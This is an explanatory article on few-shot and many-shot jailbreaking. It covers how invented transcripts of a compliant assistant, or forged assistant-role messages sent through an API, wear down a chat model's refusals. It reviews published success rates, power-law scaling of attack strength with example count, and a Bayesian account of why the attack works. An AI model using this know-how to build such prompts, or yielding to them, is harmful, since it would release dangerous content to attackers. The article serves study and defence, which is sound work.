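# Few-shot and many-shot jailbreaking: how worked examples in a prompt weaken a language model's refusals

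## What an example attack is

Few-shot and many-shot jailbreaking are two versions of one method for getting a chat model to answer requests that its developer trained it to decline. A jailbreak is any input that gets a language model past such limits. The attacker writes a fictitious conversation in which an AI assistant readily answers forbidden questions, adds a real question at the end, and submits all of it to the model. Both versions can be called example attacks. Each invented request and its answer make up one shot. Few-shot attacks use from one to about twenty shots, and many-shot attacks use dozens or hundreds.

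The attack works only through the text of the prompt and does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

### How a chat model reads a prompt

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It builds its answer by adding a token and repeating the computation. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, the software shortens it, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave.

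A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of text. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the scheme that almost all chat models share, in which special tokens divide this sequence into roles. System text holds the operator's standing instructions, user text comes from the person typing, and assistant text is the model's own side of the conversation. In training, the model learns to treat system text as authoritative and to expect that user text may contain typos, rudeness and harmful requests. Assistant text in the training data mostly shows the model following instructions while keeping within its limits on harm, and training aims to improve the text in this role.

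Nothing in the sequence proves who wrote each message, because the application sets the role markers. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends text to a model, lets developers submit any series of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced. Developers may have an honest reason to do this, such as restoring a saved conversation, but an attacker can also use it to fabricate the model's earlier replies.

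### Learning from the prompt, and learning to refuse

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "dog: chien", "bread: pain" and "house: maison", and then "window:". A capable model continues with "fenêtre", although nobody mentioned French or translation. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied the ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They gave GPT-3 examples only in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training and typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as the experimenters allowed. Brown and colleagues left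 open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training, and the same uncertainty applies to harmful examples.

Developers train a model to refuse before they release it. They first fine-tune it on sample conversations, some of which show an assistant declining a request. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good answers and penalises harmful ones. This training changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline certain requests.

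In an example attack, these two kinds of learning conflict, because the pattern in the prompt makes the model more likely to answer a request that it was trained to refuse.

### The structure of the attack

An example attack is a prompt that shows a model invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, followed by the real request. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write the structure as a list:

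$$P = [x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x]$$

Each $x_i$ is a request the model should refuse, each $y_i$ is a compliant answer, and $k$ is the number of shots. The last item, $x$, is the real request, and it comes without an answer so that the model will supply one.

The prompt only has to show the model a text in which requests like these get answers. It doesn't need to argue with the model, order it to drop its rules or give it a character to play. Wei and colleagues point out that the examples can be about different subjects from the real request. Word pairs teach a model a particular task, whereas these examples convey a general way of treating forbidden requests.

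Researchers still define the attack in much the same way. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the many-shot version as an attacker filling the context with harmful question-and-answer demonstrations.

### What the refusals protect

Most discussion of jailbreaks concerns hazardous instructions. OpenAI tells its models not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, and names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in particular. A general account of these subjects is often acceptable, so whether a model should answer depends as much on the level of detail as on the topic.

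Refusals also protect information in the prompt itself. An operator's hidden instructions may contain business rules, or a password that a user should not see. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) classes the extraction of such material as information leakage, and mentions a game by Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a model called Gandalf. An operator can keep such a secret safe by leaving it out of the context window.

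Memorised text is harder to remove because it is stored in the weights. Models can reproduce parts of their training data, including personal details and copyrighted works. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research that found models leaked memorised personal information, and that the risk rose with model size or with few-shot examples. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should decline to give the full lyrics of a song still in copyright, or an elected official's personal phone number, even if the information is available online.

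The evidence on example attacks covers these kinds of content unevenly. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the main study of the many-shot version, Anil, Durmus and colleagues built their own tests around requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, yes/no questions that probe for malign personality traits, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. Although insults are not protected content, they count as a success for the attack because refusal training had also taught the model to avoid them.

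### Four things that resemble it

In an example attack, the attacker writes both sides of a conversation, and the model produces nothing until the whole history is in place. A user can also weaken a model's refusals over a real conversation, by starting with a harmless question and asking for slightly more each time. In that case the model writes every answer itself, and both the model and any monitoring the provider runs have a chance to stop the attack at each turn.

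An example attack differs from what security researchers call prompt injection, in which an outsider targets the user by planting commands in a document. OpenAI gives the case of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary, without noticing that it contains a command to search the user's email for sensitive numbers and forward them. In 2023, many writers used "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. In an example attack, the user is normally the attacker, and the prompt may contain no command apart from the final request. The categories can overlap, since an outsider could also plant examples in a document.

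Fine-tuning a model on harmful data also teaches by example, but it requires access to the training process and changes the weights, so the damage carries over into every later conversation. An example attack leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends with the prompt that contains it. Some theorists still see the two as related. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* builds on work that interprets in-context learning as a form of implicit fine-tuning, and uses the idea to explain why harmful examples shift a model's internal state. This explanation concerns the mechanism, and an operator deciding what to repair still needs to know whether the change is in the weights or in the prompt.

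A single disguised request contains no examples and hides what it asks for behind a rewording, an argument or a code. It works if the model recovers the meaning but doesn't treat the request as forbidden. In an example attack, the final request can be stated plainly. Rao and colleagues classify encoded text as an "orthographic" technique and misleading examples as a "semantic" one, but note that one attack often combines several techniques.

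### Hard cases

A whole dialogue pasted into one message counts as an example attack, because the definition depends on the invented exchanges, however they reach the model. Anil and colleagues note that the plain form of their attack requires API access, because products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users insert an invented history. A user of those products can still type out a transcript, but every word of it then carries the user's marker, including the lines attributed to the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery also treated both forms as attacks when they built a defence. Half of the attack examples they used for training had the genuine role markers, and the other half put the conversation in a single user turn under imitation labels.

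A real conversation in which the model has already complied is harder to classify. It falls outside the definition because nobody invented the exchanges, so it counts as gradual persuasion or a simple failure to refuse. But the model may receive exactly the same tokens as it would in an example attack, and a real history of compliance can affect it as an invented one would. A transcript saved from one session and submitted in another does count as an example attack, because the exchanges never took place in the second session.

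OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, in what the company calls the chain of command, and puts assistant messages at the bottom, with no authority. The model should not let lower-ranking text, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. If a model followed this rule perfectly, neither a forged conversation history nor a genuine one would weaken a refusal, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* still places the chain of command at the core of the scheme.

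A prompt whose examples show only refusals has the same structure as the attack, with a [refusal] in place of each compliant answer, but it makes the model more likely to refuse. Wei and colleagues proposed such prompts as a protection, called In-Context Defense, in the paper that introduced their attack. A list of harmful requests therefore doesn't by itself make a prompt an attack, and a filter that looked only at the requests would block the defence too.

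### From few-shot to many-shot

In May 2023, Rao and colleagues listed "few-shot hacking" among the known jailbreak techniques, but their category was wider than the definition used here. Their example corrupts a sentiment-labelling task by attaching wrong labels to sentences, and involves no refusal. In October 2023, Wei and colleagues described the attack in its current form, in which a set of answered harmful requests precedes a new one, and named it the In-Context Attack. They reported that a few examples could succeed against GPT-4.

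Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed the many-shot version on 2 April 2024. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company said it had briefed other AI developers in advance, shared the details in confidence with academic researchers, and already put some mitigations in place on its own systems. In its tests, mainly on Claude 2.0, models still refused when the prompt contained a handful of invented dialogues, but not when it contained many more, up to 256.

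Anthropic said it published the attack because the problem had proved hard to solve and it wanted other researchers to help find a fix. It also wanted developers to share such discoveries openly, and it thought others would soon find the attack on their own. This last argument was strong, since the short version was already in the literature and the long version only adds more examples. Anthropic also judged that the models of early 2024 did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but that future ones might, so it was a good time to work on the problem. That judgement about risk does not apply to later models.

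The context window had grown between the two versions. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of the short tasks that Brown and colleagues gave it. They called any number in that range "few-shot", but work on jailbreaks now usually uses the term more narrowly. At the start of 2023, a typical window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. By April 2024, Anthropic noted, some models could accept 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

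Invented dialogues use up that space quickly, because each compliant answer may run from a sentence to several paragraphs. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues tried on harmful requests came to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those held the full 256 exchanges, each exchange took about 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have held about fourteen. Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, has a 4,096-token window, which limited the number of shots Anil's team could test on it. Ackerman and Panickssery, working later with a window of 8,192 tokens, could reliably fit about 49 exchanges from one of their sets of harmful questions. Prompts could hold hundreds of full-length examples only after developers enlarged the window so that customers could submit whole books and codebases.

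## How the effect grows from one example to hundreds

In nearly every published test, a model complies more often as the number of examples in the prompt rises, but the number needed varies widely. In 2023, ten to twenty examples were enough to move GPT-4 from near-total refusal to frequent compliance, while Claude 2.0 still refused most harmful requests after 64. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are less useful to a defender today than the shape of the curve relating compliance to the number of examples, which helps predict the effect of a longer prompt.

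### One to twenty examples

Wei and colleagues tested their In-Context Attack on four chat models: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen, which are openly available and have about 7 billion weights each, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used up to twenty examples and averaged the results over three runs.

The test requests came from two public collections. AdvBench contains about 500 harmful requests. HarmBench is newer and also includes requests that come with a supporting text and requests for copyrighted material. Wei's team took its examples from AdvBench, so the examples resembled the requests in the AdvBench test. The HarmBench test measured how far the effect carried over to requests from another source.

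On AdvBench, the team judged success by searching each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and by having a language model trained as a judge assess whether the reply was harmful. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. Phrase matching alone is unreliable because a model can refuse in unexpected words, or give no real answer without using any listed phrase. On HarmBench, the team used only the benchmark's own judge model, which kept the results comparable with those published for other attacks.

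Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent, first on AdvBench and then on HarmBench.

| Examples | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 19 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 11 |
| 1 | 8 / 24 | 0 / 19 | 1 / 10 | 0 / 11 |
| 5 | 45 / 59 | 12 / 38 | 43 / 43 | 1 / 12 |
| 10 | 87 / 60 | 58 / 50 | 50 / 46 | 46 / 32 |
| 15 | 89 / 62 | – | 55 / 53 | 79 / 55 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 / 65 |

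The blanks mark prompts that did not fit in the model's context window. The three open models had 4,096-token windows, which held at most fifteen examples, or ten for Llama 2 because its system message was very long.

On AdvBench, GPT-4's rate went from 0% with one example to 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. On HarmBench, the judge counted 11% of GPT-4's replies as harmful before the team added any examples. The rate rose to 65% with examples, so they account for 54 points of it.

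The ranking of the models also depends on how many examples the test uses. With five examples, GPT-4 was the most resistant of the four, at 1% on AdvBench against 12% for Llama 2 and more than 40% for the others. With fifteen, it reached 79%, well above Qwen.

Wei and colleagues also compared their results with HarmBench's published figures for other attacks. Across five open models, the examples succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, compared with 58.8% for the best other method, which uses a model's weights to search for an effective string of characters. On GPT-4, whose weights are not public, the examples succeeded 65% of the time and the best other method 43%. Using examples requires no search and only one pass through the model, yet it worked at least as well as methods that need a great deal of computing.

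### From a handful to hundreds

Anil and colleagues measured the effect with up to 256 examples. They used three kinds of task (harmful requests, yes/no personality questions and insults) and defined success differently for each.

To test harmful requests, the researchers had a model with no refusal training generate about 10,000 questions in four categories, and used samples of these. A classifier built on Claude 2.0 sorted refusals from harmful replies, and agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 test cases. On the personality questions, a reply counted as a successful attack if it expressed a trait such as psychopathy or narcissism. The insult task used 568 ordinary questions on subjects such as opera or buying a guitar.

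The paper summarizes its result on Claude 2.0 as no effect with five examples and a consistent effect with 256. Its detailed figures for harmful requests, which show the percentage of harmful replies in each category with up to 205 examples, are less uniform.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
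| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The rates are close to zero with up to eight examples, where 0.4% is one reply in 256. They rise steeply in every category between 16 and 64 examples and are still rising at 205. Even at 205 examples, Claude 2.0 refused about six in ten of the violent or hateful requests.

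Insults took far fewer examples with the same model, Claude 2.0. About eight were enough to make more than half of its replies insulting, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. Deceptive requests needed about 128 examples to reach the same halfway point. The number of examples an attack needs therefore depends on the behaviour it targets as well as on the model.

Anil and colleagues compared five models on the personality questions: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (a later version than the one in Wei's tests), Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough for all five to adopt the unwanted trait almost without exception. This is the broadest result in the paper, but it comes from the easiest task, which requires only a one-word answer that gives the attacker no dangerous information. The result does not establish that 128 examples would have drawn detailed harmful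 instructions from GPT-4 or Mistral.

A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using 200 standard requests from HarmBench and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in HarmBench's results for the same model. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial attempt at replication. They also warn against taking the low success rates in some categories as evidence that the model resists those requests better. The categories with the lowest rates had the fewest distinct requests in the benchmark, so the prompts contained the fewest examples from them.

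Claude 2.0 seems much harder to jailbreak with examples than the GPT-4 of June 2023, which complied with 65% of HarmBench requests after only twenty examples. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges and different parts of the benchmark. Anil and colleagues concluded that the training methods of the time were sufficient against few-shot attacks and failed only against many-shot ones. That holds for Claude 2.0 on harmful requests, but it is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' GPT-4 result.

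### Measuring change before the attack succeeds

A success rate near zero can hide a large increase in a model's chance of giving a forbidden answer. Suppose that chance rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A tester who asked 256 questions before and after the increase would almost certainly see no successes either time and conclude that nothing had changed.

Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability itself. For any piece of text, a language model can compute how likely it would have been to write that text as its answer. The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of this probability:

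$$\text{NLL} = -\ln P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

An answer that the model is certain to give has a negative log-likelihood of 0. A probability of 37% corresponds to about 1, 5% to about 3, and one in 22,000 to about 10. Lower values mean a more probable answer, so a falling value during an attack that uses worked examples means the refusal is weakening. When the probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the value falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is easy to detect.

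The team took a harmful answer written in advance, measured its negative log-likelihood after prompts with different numbers of examples, and averaged the results over many questions. The measurement takes little compute. A model calculates the probability of each answer in a long prompt from the text before it, so one pass through a prompt of 100 exchanges gives a measurement at every length up to 100. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which Google did not provide, so the comparison excluded Google's models.

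A long answer can have a high negative log-likelihood even if the model complies nearly every time, because the measure reflects the probability of one exact wording. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative log-likelihood is the sum of theirs. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90%, the total is about 10.5, and the chance of getting exactly that answer is about one in 38,000. In the tests on harmful requests, the negative log-likelihoods were still in the hundreds with 64 examples in the prompt, when the attack already succeeded on about a third of the requests in three of the four categories.

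So the measure shows whether a particular harmful answer is becoming more or less likely, but its absolute level is directly meaningful only for very short answers such as "yes" or "no". For open-ended requests, a defender also needs the success rate.

### The power law

Across all three kinds of task, Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-likelihood follows a simple formula:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

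Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test questions and sets of examples, and $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data for a given model and task.

- $C$ sets the height of the curve at the start. With one example, $n^{-\alpha}$ equals 1 and the value is $C + K$. A high $C$ means a model that begins far from complying.
- $\alpha$ sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate. If $\alpha$ were 0, added examples would have no effect.
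- $K$ is a floor. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the value approaches $K$, which no number of examples can bring it below.

A relation of this kind, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is called a power law. When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\ln(\text{NLL}) = \ln C - \alpha \ln n$$

On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this equation gives a straight line with intercept $\ln C$ and slope $-\alpha$. A positive $K$ makes the line curve and flatten toward the right.

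Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the first term by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$. Going from one example to two therefore has the same proportional effect as going from 128 to 256. Each added example has less effect than the one before, but an attacker can keep doubling the number of examples if the context window is large enough.

The formula has no value when $n$ is zero, because it would require dividing by zero. It also fits less well for the first few examples, and the models in the comparison reached the straight part of the line only after enough of them. Anil and colleagues tried a modified version for this reason:

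$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

In this version, the curve is nearly flat when $n$ is well below $n_c$ and becomes an ordinary power law when $n$ is well above it. It accurately fit the personality results for an older family of Anthropic models, even for small $n$. The team says the fit might be better simply because this version has one more adjustable parameter.

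The law held in every category of harmful request on Claude 2.0, with similar slopes despite very different content, and for all five models on the personality questions. Curves of the same shape appeared on six harmless question-answering tasks, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. But the published curves have no error bars and end at a few hundred examples, so using the formula to predict the effect of ten thousand is extrapolation.

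### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker wants a one-word answer from a model and counts the attack as working once the answer's average negative log-likelihood falls to 1, or a probability of about 37%. Let $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$.

With one example in the prompt, the value is 8, and the model gives the forbidden answer about once in 3,000 attempts. With four examples the value is $8/\sqrt{4} = 4$, a probability of about 2%. With sixteen it is 2, or about 14%. With 64 it reaches the threshold of 1, and with 256 it is 0.5, a probability of about 61%. The success rate stays near zero for the first few examples and then rises rapidly, although the formula has no jump in it. A steady decline in the value can therefore look like a threshold when testers count successes, as in the results for Claude 2.0, which showed no effect at five examples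 and a strong one in the hundreds.

For a threshold $T$ above $K$, the number of examples needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{T - K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The table applies it to different versions of the same invented model, with $T = 1$.

| $C$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | no number is enough |

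Doubling $C$ makes the model twice as resistant at the start, and the attacker then needs four times as many examples, 256 instead of 64. Halving $\alpha$ has a far larger effect because it squares the number, raising it from 64 to 4,096. If each exchange takes about 270 tokens, as in the estimate for the longest prompts on harmful requests, 64 examples fill about 17,000 tokens and 256 fill about 69,000. Both fit easily in a window of a million tokens. The 4,096 examples would take about 1.1 million tokens and need a larger window.

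In the last row, the floor lies above the threshold. The value is 3 with 64 examples and about 2.1 with 4,096. It never falls below 2, so the probability of the forbidden answer never exceeds about 14%, however long the prompt. This is the only version of the model that is safe from the attack at every window size, and only if the attacker needs a 37% chance of success. A floor of 2 is still too low to offer real protection, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, ten of them near the floor would succeed at least once about 77% of the time.

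A floor is also hard to detect. If the invented model had a floor of $K = 0.1$ instead of 0, its value at 64 examples would be 1.1 instead of 1.0, a difference that ordinary scatter in the data could hide. Telling the two curves apart would require much longer prompts.

Because of this arithmetic, Anil and colleagues judge a defence by which of the three numbers it changes. In their view, a lasting fix has to flatten the slope or raise the floor, because a higher intercept only means that the attack needs more examples to work.

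### Topic, format and model size

An attacker may have no examples on the topic of the real request, particularly if it concerns dangerous knowledge that the attacker lacks. Anil and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 2.0 deceptive questions after examples about other things. Examples from only the discrimination category did not work. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. In most of the other categories, mismatched examples were weaker than matching ones but still grew more effective as their number rose. The HarmBench replication had similar results. Examples from the same category as the request helped, mainly when there were few of them, but the attack didn't depend on them.

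These results extend the observation by Wei and colleagues that the examples need not match the request. A defender therefore can't rely on an attacker's ignorance of a subject. The results also show that variety matters, since a narrow set of examples seems to weaken refusals for only one kind of content. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough set might serve as a "universal" jailbreak for any request, but they did not build one.

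The format of the invented dialogue had less influence. Changing the speaker labels shifted the intercept but barely changed the slope, so a filter that looks only for the standard labels offers little protection. Over a long prompt, the model's internal representation of the unfamiliar labels came to resemble that of the standard ones, so the model appears to learn what they mean from the examples. Combining the examples with another known jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed.

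Anil and colleagues attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and found that the larger ones had steeper slopes (higher values of $\alpha$) and needed fewer examples. In the invented case above, raising $\alpha$ by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, would halve the number of examples from 64 to 32. Anthropic called the finding particularly concerning because the largest models are also potentially the most harmful.

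The link between model size and slope may not hold for every task. Anil and colleagues fitted a formula to results from two harmless tests, TruthfulQA and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. In this formula, size does not affect the slope and changes only the term that replaces $K$. The formula accurately described an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights on both tests, but failed on the psychopathy questions. Whether a larger model is more exposed seems to depend on the task.

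### Measurements on newer models

Few researchers have published many-shot measurements on models released in 2025 or 2026. One source is *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, by Kejia Chen and colleagues, who tested four models without any added defence as a baseline. Their prompts held between 32 and 256 examples.

The two small open models in the test, both from 2024, remained easy to attack. The attack's success rate peaked at 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 examples, and rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. The attack worked much less often on the larger models. At 256 examples it succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of requests to DeepSeek-V3, though both rates had risen with the length of the prompt.

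Chen and colleagues also report success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a table labelled as showing results for 32 examples. The label is doubtful because the same table lists 63.5% for Llama 3.1 and 39.5% for Qwen2.5, which the text gives as the figures for 64 and 256 examples. The low rates also don't mean that the models resist jailbreaks in general, since an automated attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded on 89.3% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, compared with 10.2% for the many-shot attack.

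A success rate near 10% at 256 examples looks like progress compared with 31% at 128 examples on Claude 2.0, but the cause can't be determined from the rate alone. The newer models may have a higher intercept, in which case adding examples would still weaken their refusals. They may instead have a flatter slope, or a floor beyond which more examples have no further effect. If outsiders can reach a model only through its API, the provider may also be running filters around it, and the result would then describe the whole service.

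The choice of how to judge success adds to the uncertainty. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) includes a many-shot test on HarmBench with 0 to 256 examples and three attempts per request. The researchers wanted to compare ordinary models with versions from which they had pruned some of the weights, but found that neither of two common ways of judging success reliably told the two kinds of model apart. One looks for refusal phrases. The other uses Llama Guard 3, a model that checks whether a reply contains harmful content, but not whether the content answers the question. A many-shot prompt is full of harmful text, and a model damaged by pruning may repeat some of it. The repetition then counts as a success, although the attacker has learned nothing new.

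Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their main judge, so some of their successes may be echoes of this kind. The problem is probably worse for damaged models than for intact ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also reports results from StrongREJECT, which scores how much a reply helps with the forbidden request. By that measure, the intact models still became more harmful as the number of examples grew, so echoes cannot account for the whole increase.

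The most recent figures come from *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (September 2026), which reports success rates, in percent, for attacks that use images against models that accept both images and text. The prompts contained 0, 4, 8 or 12 harmful examples.

| Examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.5 | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 19.7 | 38.2 | 22.8 |
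| 4 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 | 45.9 |
| 8 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 67.6 | 51.9 |
| 12 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 |

The rates rise at every step by far more than the reported variation of one to three points. Twelve examples more than tripled the rate for GPT-5.4 and nearly tripled it for Gemini-3.5. These image attacks already succeeded fairly often with no examples, so the table shows what examples add to an attack that partly works. Twelve examples in plain text might not jailbreak the same models, and the table doesn't cover prompts with several hundred examples.

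The larger Qwen model, with 30 billion weights, was harder to attack at every length than the one with 2 billion. But its attack success rate rose slightly more over the twelve examples, by 41 points compared with 35. This is consistent with a larger model starting out more resistant and learning faster from the prompt, but a six-point difference between two models is weak evidence for either.

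## Why examples work: the model infers which assistant it is

The power law describes how quickly refusals weaken as examples accumulate, but it doesn't explain why they weaken. The most developed explanation is that a language model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it can continue a conversation as many kinds of assistant, including one that answers every request. A prompt full of compliant answers looks more like a conversation with that assistant than with a careful one, so the model is more likely to answer the next request too.

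Researchers call this account Bayesian, after Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence changes a probability. Suppose a bag holds 999 fair coins and one trick coin that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The odds that it is the trick coin start at 1 to 999, and each head doubles them, because the trick coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads. After ten heads the odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even, although the coin hasn't changed. On this account, the examples in a prompt work like the tosses, by supplying evidence that an improbable kind of assistant is speaking.

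### The mixture and the evidence

Wei and colleagues write the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and $P_H$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that a wholly harmful source and a wholly safe one would give it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the prior of harmful behaviour, meaning the harmful source's share before the model has read any examples. Refusal training pushes $\lambda$ down, but Wei and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect exactly zero, because language is complex and the training data contain toxic text.

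A prompt changes these shares. The probability of an answer given a prompt equals the probability of the prompt and answer together, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. In a mixture, this division gives more weight to whichever source made the prompt more probable. If $w_H$ and $w_S$ are the two weights after the examples, then

$$\frac{w_H}{w_S} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{P_H(\text{examples})}{P_S(\text{examples})}$$

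"Inference" here means a pattern in the model's probabilities, which several kinds of internal mechanisms could produce. The model doesn't have to hold a belief or consider what it is to show this pattern.

### How many examples are enough

Wei and colleagues turn the mixture into a number of examples by adding three assumptions.

- Both sources give every request the same probability, so only the answers count as evidence.
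- Each source ignores earlier exchanges. The examples can then act only by changing the weights of the two sources.
- The sources differ clearly. For any harmful request, the harmful source's most likely answer is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable under that source as under the safe one, for some fixed $\Delta$ above zero. The reverse holds for the safe source's most likely answer.

If the attacker's examples use those most likely harmful answers, each one multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\Delta}$. The theorem scores the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1 and asks how many examples bring the model's expected score within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful source's own. This many suffice:

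$$k \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For illustration, let $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the harmful source starts with a share of one in a thousand, the three logarithms are 0.69, 6.91 and 2.30. They add up to 9.9, so ten examples are enough. If refusal training makes the harmful source a thousand times less probable, cutting its share to one in a million, the total rises to 16.8 and the attacker needs 17 examples, only seven more than before.

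The next table follows the harmful source's weight in both cases, if each example supplies exactly $\Delta = 1$.

| Examples | Starting share 0.001 | Starting share 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The weight follows an S-shaped curve, and a smaller prior moves the curve to the right without making it less steep. The number of examples needed depends far more on the evidence in each example than on the prior. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the same two models would need 100 and 169 examples, so a theorem that seems to be about few-shot attacks can also describe a model that complies only after a hundred or more examples.

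For examples that show refusals, the formula has $1-\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.001$ that logarithm is almost zero, and the formula gives just under three examples. Fewer refusals are needed than harmful examples because the prior already favours the safe source. Wei and colleagues note that this agrees with their experiments, in which one or two refusals were enough for the defence. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because a model with a harmful share of 0.001 already behaves almost exactly like its safe source with no examples. Three is therefore a generous upper limit, not an estimate of how many refusals the defence requires. The theorem also assumes a plain harmful request, so it doesn't cover a prompt in which something else has already raised the harmful source's weight, which is when an operator most needs the refusals to work.

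The assumption of a single harmful source conflicts with Anil and colleagues' results on mismatched topics. Varied examples led Claude 2.0 to answer deceptive requests, but examples of discrimination alone did not. With one harmful source, either set should have worked. A natural fix is to assume many sources, such as an assistant that is merely bigoted and one that answers anything. Examples on one subject fit both assistants, and only a varied set favours the second. But the revised theory needs a prior for every kind of assistant, and it no longer predicts a definite number of examples needed.

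### The limit argument

Wolf (2023) made a more general version of the argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, before Wei and colleagues described their attack. The paper gives a proof that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that grows with the length of the prompt. If the proof holds, training that weakens a behaviour without removing it can't make a model safe against every prompt.

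Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) gave the full argument in a conference paper with the same title. They score each sentence from −1 to +1 on a given behaviour, such as politeness, and split the model into a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If $\lambda$ is again the share of the bad part, a prompt of the following length, in sentences, brings the model's average score within $\varepsilon$ of the bad part's level or below it:

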